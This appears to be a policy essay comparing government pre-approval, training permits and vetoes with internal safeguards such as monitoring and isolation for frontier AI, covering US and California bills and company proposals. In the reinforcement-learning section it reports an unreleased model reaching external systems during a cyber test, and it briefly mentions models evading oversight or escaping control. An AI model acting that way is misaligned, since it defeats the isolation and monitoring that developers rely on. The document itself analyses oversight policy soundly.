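# Government Pre-Approval and Internal Safeguards in Frontier AI Development

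## The dispute and the stages at which a model can be checked

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Such models write software, help with scientific research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model could also do damage that nobody intended. Most people in this dispute agree that these risks exist but disagree about what should constrain developers. One camp wants to require companies to get approval from an outside authority, usually a government agency, before they train, use or release a model. The other would rely on monitoring, closed computing environments and review inside the companies, and on courts to make a company pay if its model does harm.

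Under the rules described in *United States*, a November 2026 overview by the lawyer Tam, an American company's own managers can decide to start a training run that uses $100 million worth of computing power without asking a government first. The overview describes federal safeguards that are largely voluntary, stricter bills that Congress has not passed, and state laws that mostly concern disclosure and audits. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

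### From plan to release

During planning, the company chooses the data, the size of the model and the computing power. No model exists yet, so a check can only examine the company, such as how well it guards its computers or whether it could shut the run down. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that an authority could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new run. They hoped that researchers might find scaling laws for danger, meaning regular relationships that would let a developer predict a model's harmful abilities from its data, algorithm and computing power. But they also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably.

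The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This can take several months. The model does little except predict at this stage, so the main dangers are that someone steals the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model) or that a harmful ability appears unnoticed. Developers can leave material out of the data. As a modest example, Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had reduced the amount of erotic text in the data for GPT-4. Developers can also test the unfinished model. Companies commonly save a copy partway through training, and Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be sensible to require them to assess such copies for dangerous capabilities.

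In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. For GPT-4, much of the scoring came from human feedback on its answers. Developers now also let models practise with tools, which can give them access to things outside the training environment. The two most important safeguards at this stage are isolation and monitoring. Isolation means technical limits on what a model can reach, such as running it in an environment without internet access. A monitor is a system, usually automated, that reads a model's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or stop the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its isolation and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during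 an internal cyber test. The test had led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the model was unreleased, an authority with power only over releases would have had no decision to make.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Release can come months later. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it to the public. A model used internally may have access to the company's code and may help build its own successor. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a company might never release some models, instead using them to develop intellectual property that it sells in another form. The checks available at this stage are a review before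 staff get access, limits on the model's permissions, and continuous monitoring while it works.

Once a model is released, people outside the company can deliberately misuse it. A company that offers its model as an online service can widen access gradually, watch for abuse and cut off offenders, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights. Weights can also spread when they are shared with a limited group. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Testing also has to continue after release, because users extend models in ways that developers did not foresee. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after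 it.

An authority that checks a model earlier can prevent more but has less evidence to judge by. Before training, it has no model to test. Before release, it can have months of test results, but the company may already have been using the model internally during those months.

### Terms, and three separate questions

Both camps say they want "oversight" and "control", but these words have several meanings, so people can agree that frontier AI needs more oversight while wanting opposite laws. For Anderljung and colleagues, oversight is something a government does to companies. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, "limited human oversight" describes a model that acts without people watching it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, lists the risk of a model "circumventing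 oversight mechanisms", where oversight means a set of barriers around the model. A developer "controls" a model under SB 1047 roughly as an owner controls a car, whereas Anderljung and colleagues use "controllability" for how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends.

Pre-approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until an outside authority has agreed to it. A licence is a company's standing permission to carry on an activity, which the authority can withdraw. A training permit covers one training run. Writers often speak of "licensing" a single model for release, which is pre-approval of that release. A veto is the power to stop a training run, use or release, or to reject the evaluation offered in its support. Internal safeguards are the monitoring, isolation, testing and review that a developer runs on its own models.

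Proposals for checking frontier models can vary separately in who decides, when they decide and what evidence they use, but arguments about pre-approval tend to conflate these. An earlier version of the California bill SB 1047 would have required the developer itself to determine, before training, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The MONITOR Act, one of several federal bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would have a regulator decide just before release.

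The question of who decides also remains even when everyone supports the rule. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new regulation, found it practical in principle to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop the next ones. But he asked who would set the criteria and who would judge a model safe enough for that work.

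The crudest evidence about a model's risk is the amount of computing power used to train it. A law can set a threshold and treat every model above it as dangerous. Tests of what the model can do measure the risk more directly. The most demanding form of evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. The setting matters a great deal, since an argument that a model is safe on an isolated computer proves little about the same model with internet access.

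The quality of the evidence does not depend on whether a government makes the decision. A government with a veto could end up relying on a company's own unchecked tests. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on development and deployment. If that is right, a company could make the decision itself using audited facts.

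Legal tools also differ in when they apply. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It can make a company careful in advance, but only because the company might have to pay later. Pre-approval applies before the activity begins, and so before any harm. A third kind of tool falls between these two and consists of duties that a company must meet without having to ask permission. A court or agency can act on a breach of these duties even if nobody has been hurt. Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing with enforcement "after the fact", which here means after a rule has been breached, possibly long before any damage.

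### The positions

Supporters of pre-approval argue that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and that some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, cannot be reversed. They also argue that a company that has spent heavily on a model is a poor judge of whether to shelve it, so someone without a stake should have to agree before the company goes ahead. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, said in 2023 that the United States needed a licensing regime (quoted in Anderljung et al.). By late 2026 the idea had sponsors in Congress. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders back a bill that would require companies to get federal permits to work on "advanced" AI. Senator Adam Schiff also introduced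 the MONITOR Act.

Opponents of pre-approval argue that a developer knows more about its model than an agency would and can act faster. The developer's staff and monitors can see what a model is doing during training and stop it immediately, while an agency would learn about the model late and from the company it was judging. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government involvement, concede much of this, acknowledging that an agency short of experts risks capture by the industry and that regulation can strengthen the leading companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval of models before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

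Opponents of pre-approval favor different alternatives, however. Lorica would by default apply existing laws to AI products, sector by sector. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation, which leaves companies' voluntary promises and whatever the courts can do with existing law.

Many people want both internal safeguards and government oversight. Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step and would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that combines company testing with reviews by outside evaluators. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a grave and near-term risk (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety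 Bill*, 2026). OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026 while promising to build industry standards "with or without government support". This middle group disagrees about the narrower question of who has the final say when a company thinks its model is safe enough and an outsider does not.

### From licensing proposals to disclosure

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, some of them in the industry. On 16 May that year, Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published the same day, records their exchanges with the senators. Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models. In his written testimony he was a little softer, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold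 of capability. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed the idea of a federal AI agency.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared that July, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, though a notice in the paper says that a contributor need not endorse every claim in it. It is the fullest early statement of the licensing idea, but it is cautious. A deployment licence would let a company release a model widely once the company had shown that it met a set of safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough, because thieves can take a model before release and a company can use one internally, so they also considered a development licence. But they judged that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They wanted standards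 and expert regulators to exist first, and warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. The public was perhaps less hesitant. The paper cites one poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, and a later one in which 70 percent did.

California's legislators tried a different design in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed protection against intruders, the ability to shut everything down promptly, and a written safety protocol with a senior person responsible for it. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties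 from a weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have forbidden the use or release if an unreasonable risk remained.

SB 1047 would still have let developers decide whether to proceed, without government pre-approval. The developer would have made the assessment itself and had up to 30 days after a model's first use or release to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, but not individual models. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against a violation, damages, and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those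 maximums would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million. The bill thus combined duties that applied before any harm with financial liability afterward.

Many in Silicon Valley still opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, whose chief executive had proposed licensing the year before (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His objection was mainly about evidence. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a threshold of cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He added that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not object to acting early, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. The criticism of the threshold has force, since Anderljung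 and colleagues had themselves written that the scope of regulation should depend on more than computing power. Newsom's criticism is weaker on adaptability, because the bill required a state agency to revise the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

The mood in Washington had also changed by the time Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023, and senators now asked mainly how to stay ahead of China. In California, Newsom convened a working group after the veto, and legislators built its recommendations into a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as a light-touch approach centred on transparency. Developers would have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill set no standard for doing so. SB 1047 would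 have required developers to have an off switch, while the committee's amendments to SB 53 asked only that they disclose whether they had one. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam.

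## How licences, training permits and vetoes would work

Disclosure laws such as California's leave every decision about a model to its developer, whereas an approval regime would give someone else the final say. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on such regimes, describe approval regulation as a system in which a company must demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before a regulator lets it sell a product. They would apply it to training a model, publishing its weights and offering access to it online. They cite Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) as a version modelled on aircraft certification, which separates approval of a design from approval to manufacture copies of it. For AI, nearly all the scrutiny would go to the design, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

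A legal threshold determines which models need permission. The company notifies the authority, argues that its plan is safe and submits to tests. The authority then decides, perhaps attaching conditions, and the company can appeal. The authority can later withdraw its approval if something goes wrong. Each step can fail in a different way. The proposals now before Congress differ considerably in which steps they include.

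### Which models and companies need permission

Most proposals start with a threshold based on computing power, which is a crude measure of danger but one that a developer can estimate before training begins. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that such a threshold also leaves most of the industry unaffected, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and they start one perhaps once or twice a year.

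The two most prominent bills in Congress set different computing thresholds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the permit bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026. Its House version covers models whose training used at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, starts at 10^26. GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations by Belfield's figures, so of the two bills, only the Sanders-Casar bill would cover it.

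Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Under a separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. This seems like a mistake, because the same passage requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason a smaller model might become dangerous. If a developer reached hazardous capabilities with 5×10^25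 operations, the department would need Congress to lower the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act also classifies companies by revenue and AI development spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only these companies would have to accept continuing assessment by an outside organisation. Because a company has to meet both tests, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the assessment, and even from the duty to publish a safety framework. This gap is awkward if the concern is a company that keeps its best model for its own use.

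A law can also use capabilities as the trigger. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the model's own functions. Taken literally, the deception criterion would cover many existing chatbots, since a model that can write convincing fiction can also write a convincing lie. The definition of superintelligence has also changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that exceeds people across most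 domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A company planning a training run could not tell from either wording whether the finished model would be legal.

### Permission to train

Belfield sets out a gradual route to training permits. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks grew, regulators would require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a safety case covering the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. If a company could not show that the risk was low enough, the run would not go ahead.

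Under this route, a government could gain experience before it took on the power to refuse. Its weakness is that a safety case written before training is mostly a forecast. Belfield argues that the extra burden would be small because companies already plan and assess such expensive runs. That argument is persuasive for notification, which only requires a company to share its documents, but a permit would also make the company wait, possibly while costly chips sit idle.

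Notification also depends on companies honestly reporting what they run. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one proposal he describes, an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, which the auditor could detect without seeing the content of the work. Governments could also refuse to let a company accumulate advanced chips unless it took part. These measures assume that frontier training needs huge, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

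The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before development. They would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute covered models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Wilkins reports that the department would have complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure. The bill would first impose a pause, during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or release one that was not already out. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. It has no fixed end date, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets up the department. Because the president nominates cabinet secretaries, a president could weaken the law by choosing someone who would write weak rules, or prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

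The FRONTIER Act's registration rule resembles a licence, but it would not let the government refuse anyone. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, with nothing about the safety of any model. The specific penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. A company that only just met the bill's spending test would be spending about $900,000 a day on AI development, so the penalty would add roughly 1 percent. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. The government would learn who is building frontier models, which is useful.

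### Testing, and two kinds of veto

Once a model exists, an authority can test it instead of relying on forecasts. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing in a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The most capable models would have to undergo evaluation before public release by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. This requirement would begin once CAISI had the expertise and staff to do the evaluations. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The company would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

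Khan doubts that the testing methods are ready. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measures together with the companies. This could give the companies a large say over the content of the law, because whoever defines the benchmark, Khan points out, defines what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep final authorship. Khan also warns that, because the people who know how to test frontier models have mostly worked at frontier companies, an agency that hires them needs rules on conflicts of interest and on moving back to industry.

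An authority with veto power could block a model because the company's evaluation was inadequate, or because it accepted the evaluation and the results showed too much risk. Suppose a company reports that its model failed in all fifty attempts to help an untrained person plan a biological attack. The authority might reply that fifty attempts are too few, or that the company tested only a version trained to refuse such requests and users could undo this training. It could require better tests without claiming that the model is dangerous. If the model had instead given real help in thirty of the fifty attempts, the quality of the test would hardly matter, and the authority would have to decide whether the company's safeguards reduced the risk enough.

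An authority needs expertise in testing to reject an evaluation, but it does not need agreement on how much risk the public should accept. It could therefore start using this power before that question is settled. However, it could also block a model by repeatedly asking for more tests, without ever having to defend a finding against it. A law could limit this by requiring the authority to publish its testing standards in advance and raise all its objections at once. Blocking a model on its results is harder, because the authority would have to defend a judgement about acceptable risk against a company that knows the model better. But the authority would need that power if sound tests revealed serious risks.

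Under Belfield's proposal for release decisions, if tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, a regulator could ask for more tests, or require stronger safeguards or further training on different data. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill seems to stop short of a veto. It would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of release and oblige companies to hand over code, training data and weights on request. As Biometric Update describes the condition, companies would have to comply with the testing programme but not necessarily pass the tests.

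Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license assessors, called "independent verification organizations", and each very large developer would have to hire one. The department could revoke an assessor's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete. This is an indirect way of rejecting an evaluation, since the developer would need a new assessor but could keep using its model. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception gives assessors a good reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to fill their reports with precautionary recommendations.

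### How safe is safe enough, and what happens when time runs out

The proposals use very different standards for deciding what to allow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a company's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This sensibly allows for the fact that no useful model is perfectly safe, but it could permit alarming risks. A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with $5 billion of expected benefits would pass on a simple reading. Most of the benefits would also go to the company and its customers, while other people might bear the harm. The Commerce Department could tighten the test by writing minimum requirements, and how strict it was in practice would depend heavily on them.

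Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 sets a much higher bar for government action. A federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers to define the catastrophic risks that companies must manage all the time, well before a threat is imminent. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

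Deadlines can matter as much as standards. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have a time limit set in law, and if it missed the limit because it lacked people or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this the crux of the design, because the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. A draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year, which Khan thinks specialist salaries and classified computing facilities would strain. Khan proposes a limited extension when the agency runs late. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, a model stays unreleased until the department approves it, however long that takes. Allowing release by default benefits companies when the agency is short of staff, while blocking it by default lets the agency avoid difficult decisions by delaying them. A short extension followed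 by a compulsory written decision would reduce both problems.

### Conditions, appeals and withdrawal

An authority could attach conditions to an approval, such as limiting who may use the model, forbidding publication of its weights, or requiring better protection against theft. Belfield suggests that security requirements should become stricter as models improve. He cites a five-level security scale from RAND. In 2024, he noted that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

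If licences carry conditions, regulators would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new review. Developers update their models often, and adding a tool can affect a model's risks more than a new version does. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or release of weights that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. It leaves the exact criteria to regulators. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for re-evaluation. The agency would spend its time on trivial updates if the thresholds were too low, but if they were too high, a company could get approval for a modest model and improve it in steps that never trigger a review.

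A company that is refused a licence needs somewhere to appeal. Mark and Scher think the constitutional guarantee of due process poses little threat to approval regulation, but they advise legislators to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. This matters because withdrawing a licence that a company has relied on for years is more serious than rejecting an application. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to go to court. This protects companies from a careless or politically motivated agency, but a judge who may know nothing about AI would have to decide whether a danger is imminent, and the model might be in use in the meantime.

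Several bills would let the government stop a model that is already running in an emergency. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which could give the secretary grounds to act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause "catastrophic harm". The Sanders-Casar department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable,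 and the company could lose its authorisation.

Emergency powers of this sort require much less administration than routine approval, and they do not delay models that turn out to be safe. But they work only if someone notices the danger in time, and they are of little use once a company has published a model's weights.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | Stage | Standard | Timing |
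|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before development and again before release | Federal safety rules, with a ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Pause lasts until the department has staff and rules |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, with a licensed outside assessor; the Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Continuous, including internal use | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Assessor reports at least every six months |
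| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy runs the tests | Before release | Compliance with the testing programme | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company, after a CAISI test | Before release | CAISI recommends, without a pass mark | If CAISI misses its deadline, the company may release |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the government's request | When a threat is imminent | More than 50 people at risk, or over $1 billion in damage | No waiting period unless a judge acts |

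Anthropic had asked for a more powerful regulator four months before its October draft. On 10 June 2026 it published a policy framework alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Khan contrasts this sharply with OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, which gave the evaluator no such power. The October draft moves the power to block from an agency to a court. In practice that is closer to an emergency brake than to aircraft certification, which must happen before a new aircraft carries passengers.

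Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded standards body to review models up to 30 days before release. Industry funding could let the body pay higher salaries than a government agency can, but it would also make the body dependent on the companies it reviews. The 30-day limit would make it hard for reviewers to request a long new experiment. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, favours mandatory vetting, so support for compulsory checks before release extends well beyond those who want a pause.

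Of these designs, only the Sanders-Casar bill contains a true training permit. Most of the others focus on release or on danger that is already visible. The FRONTIER Act is unusual in covering internal use without requiring permission for it. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the assessors of very large developers would examine the same risks. Although a model could do a lot between summaries, the government would at least know that it existed.

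### Scope, incumbents and the missing test

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI, objects that a general-purpose technology is too broad for one licensing body. The same model may help a chemist and write a teenager's essay, so an agency that tried to approve every use would need to know about every field. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found a related problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a study of whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models. The regulated "product" is hard to define when many companies adapt and combine the same model, and the harms are deeply uncertain. They concluded that simply copying approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly, and recommended first learning from other kinds of regulation and from better testing.

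The best reply to Ball's objection is to narrow the licence. An agency could examine a few catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or escape from human control, and leave medical advice to medical regulators. OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act both take this approach. Khan agrees that a narrow remit is easier to administer in principle, but points out that two of those risks, loss of control and self-improvement, are the ones nobody knows how to measure. Ball's objection is therefore stronger against a general AI licence than against a test for weapons assistance.

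Approval may also favour incumbents, as the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has argued. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers across a huge business, while a newcomer may run out of money while waiting for approval. Belfield answers that the cost of compliance would be small compared with that of a frontier training run. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar point, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that linking the rules to large AI investments spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Both replies are convincing for a startup that builds products on someone else's model. They are less convincing for the few firms trying to catch up with the leaders, for whom audits and evaluations are, as Khan puts it, a tollbooth on the way into the frontier tier.

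The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could protect incumbents more directly. It would stop the release of new covered models but, according to The Standard, would not withdraw models already on sale. The leading companies could keep earning money from those while a rival with an unreleased model earned nothing. A pause that applied to everyone's training might still be justified if the danger is as great as the bill's sponsors believe. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current path, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.

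The lack of an agreed test for "safe" is a more serious problem for any licence. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of one. Defining an acceptably safe frontier model is surely harder. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of law, which would let its licensed assessors change their methods as the science improves. Safety cases are another way round the problem, because the company has to propose the evidence and the authority only has to judge whether it is convincing.

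These arrangements let a regime start without a settled test, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. If the law does not, an assessor or an official will, perhaps differently for each company. It seems reasonable to let an authority reject poor evaluations now, but to let it block a model over its results only when the evidence is fairly clear, such as when the model reliably helps novices with a known weapon. An authority with a broader veto would often have to guess about more speculative dangers.

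### Constitutional limits

In the United States, a company might also challenge an approval law as a restriction on speech. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech under the First Amendment. In the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, the author of an encryption program called Snuffle, against a rule requiring a licence to export such software. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court then distinguished code that communicates with people from machine code that only instructs a computer. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government would have more freedom to restrict the release of a model than the publication of the ideas behind it.

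Even if a court found that speech was at stake, Mark and Scher expect an approval regime to survive. Courts are extremely suspicious of prior restraints, restrictions imposed before anyone has spoken, but they have tolerated licensing systems with procedural protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and prompt access to a judge. A frontier AI law with vague standards and no deadline would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one with a short timetable and a clear right of appeal. A rule that made AI research secret would face a far stricter test, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

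The other limits come from administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot claim sweeping new powers from an old or ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to create an AI licensing power explicitly. The agency would then have to make its rules through the slow process of public notice and comment. Mark and Scher consider administrative law the largest obstacle to approval regulation, ahead of free speech. Their optimism about free speech deserves some caution, because they call approval regulation a sound policy and no court has yet ruled on model weights. Still, their analysis suggests that a careful statute could work, though it gives less support to licensing by presidential order.

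### Prospects in the new Congress

President Trump would probably veto a law requiring permits. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard, although it includes some national security measures. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has often described AI as a race with China.

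Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the superintelligence ban, wants the ban and a pause on advanced development to top the party's agenda "on day 1". But bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes, and Wilkins reports that even moderate Democrats have yet to commit. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". A federal training permit before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps after a serious accident.

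The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and it does not require permission before a release. As of late 2026 it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Companies also have a reason to like it, because it would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and auditing. OpenAI's blueprint asks for a similar override. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system can function, neither will be in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for assessors. Once the first available assessor is licensed, the largest companies would have up to a year to hire one.

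## Government review of AI models in practice

Congress had passed none of these bills by late 2026, but the US government still restricted frontier models that year. It used requests to companies, an executive order and export controls, the laws that govern which technology American companies may send abroad.

### The Mythos refusal

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fearing that hackers would misuse it, the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120. The White House opposed the expansion, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street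 Journal first reported the opposition on 29 April.

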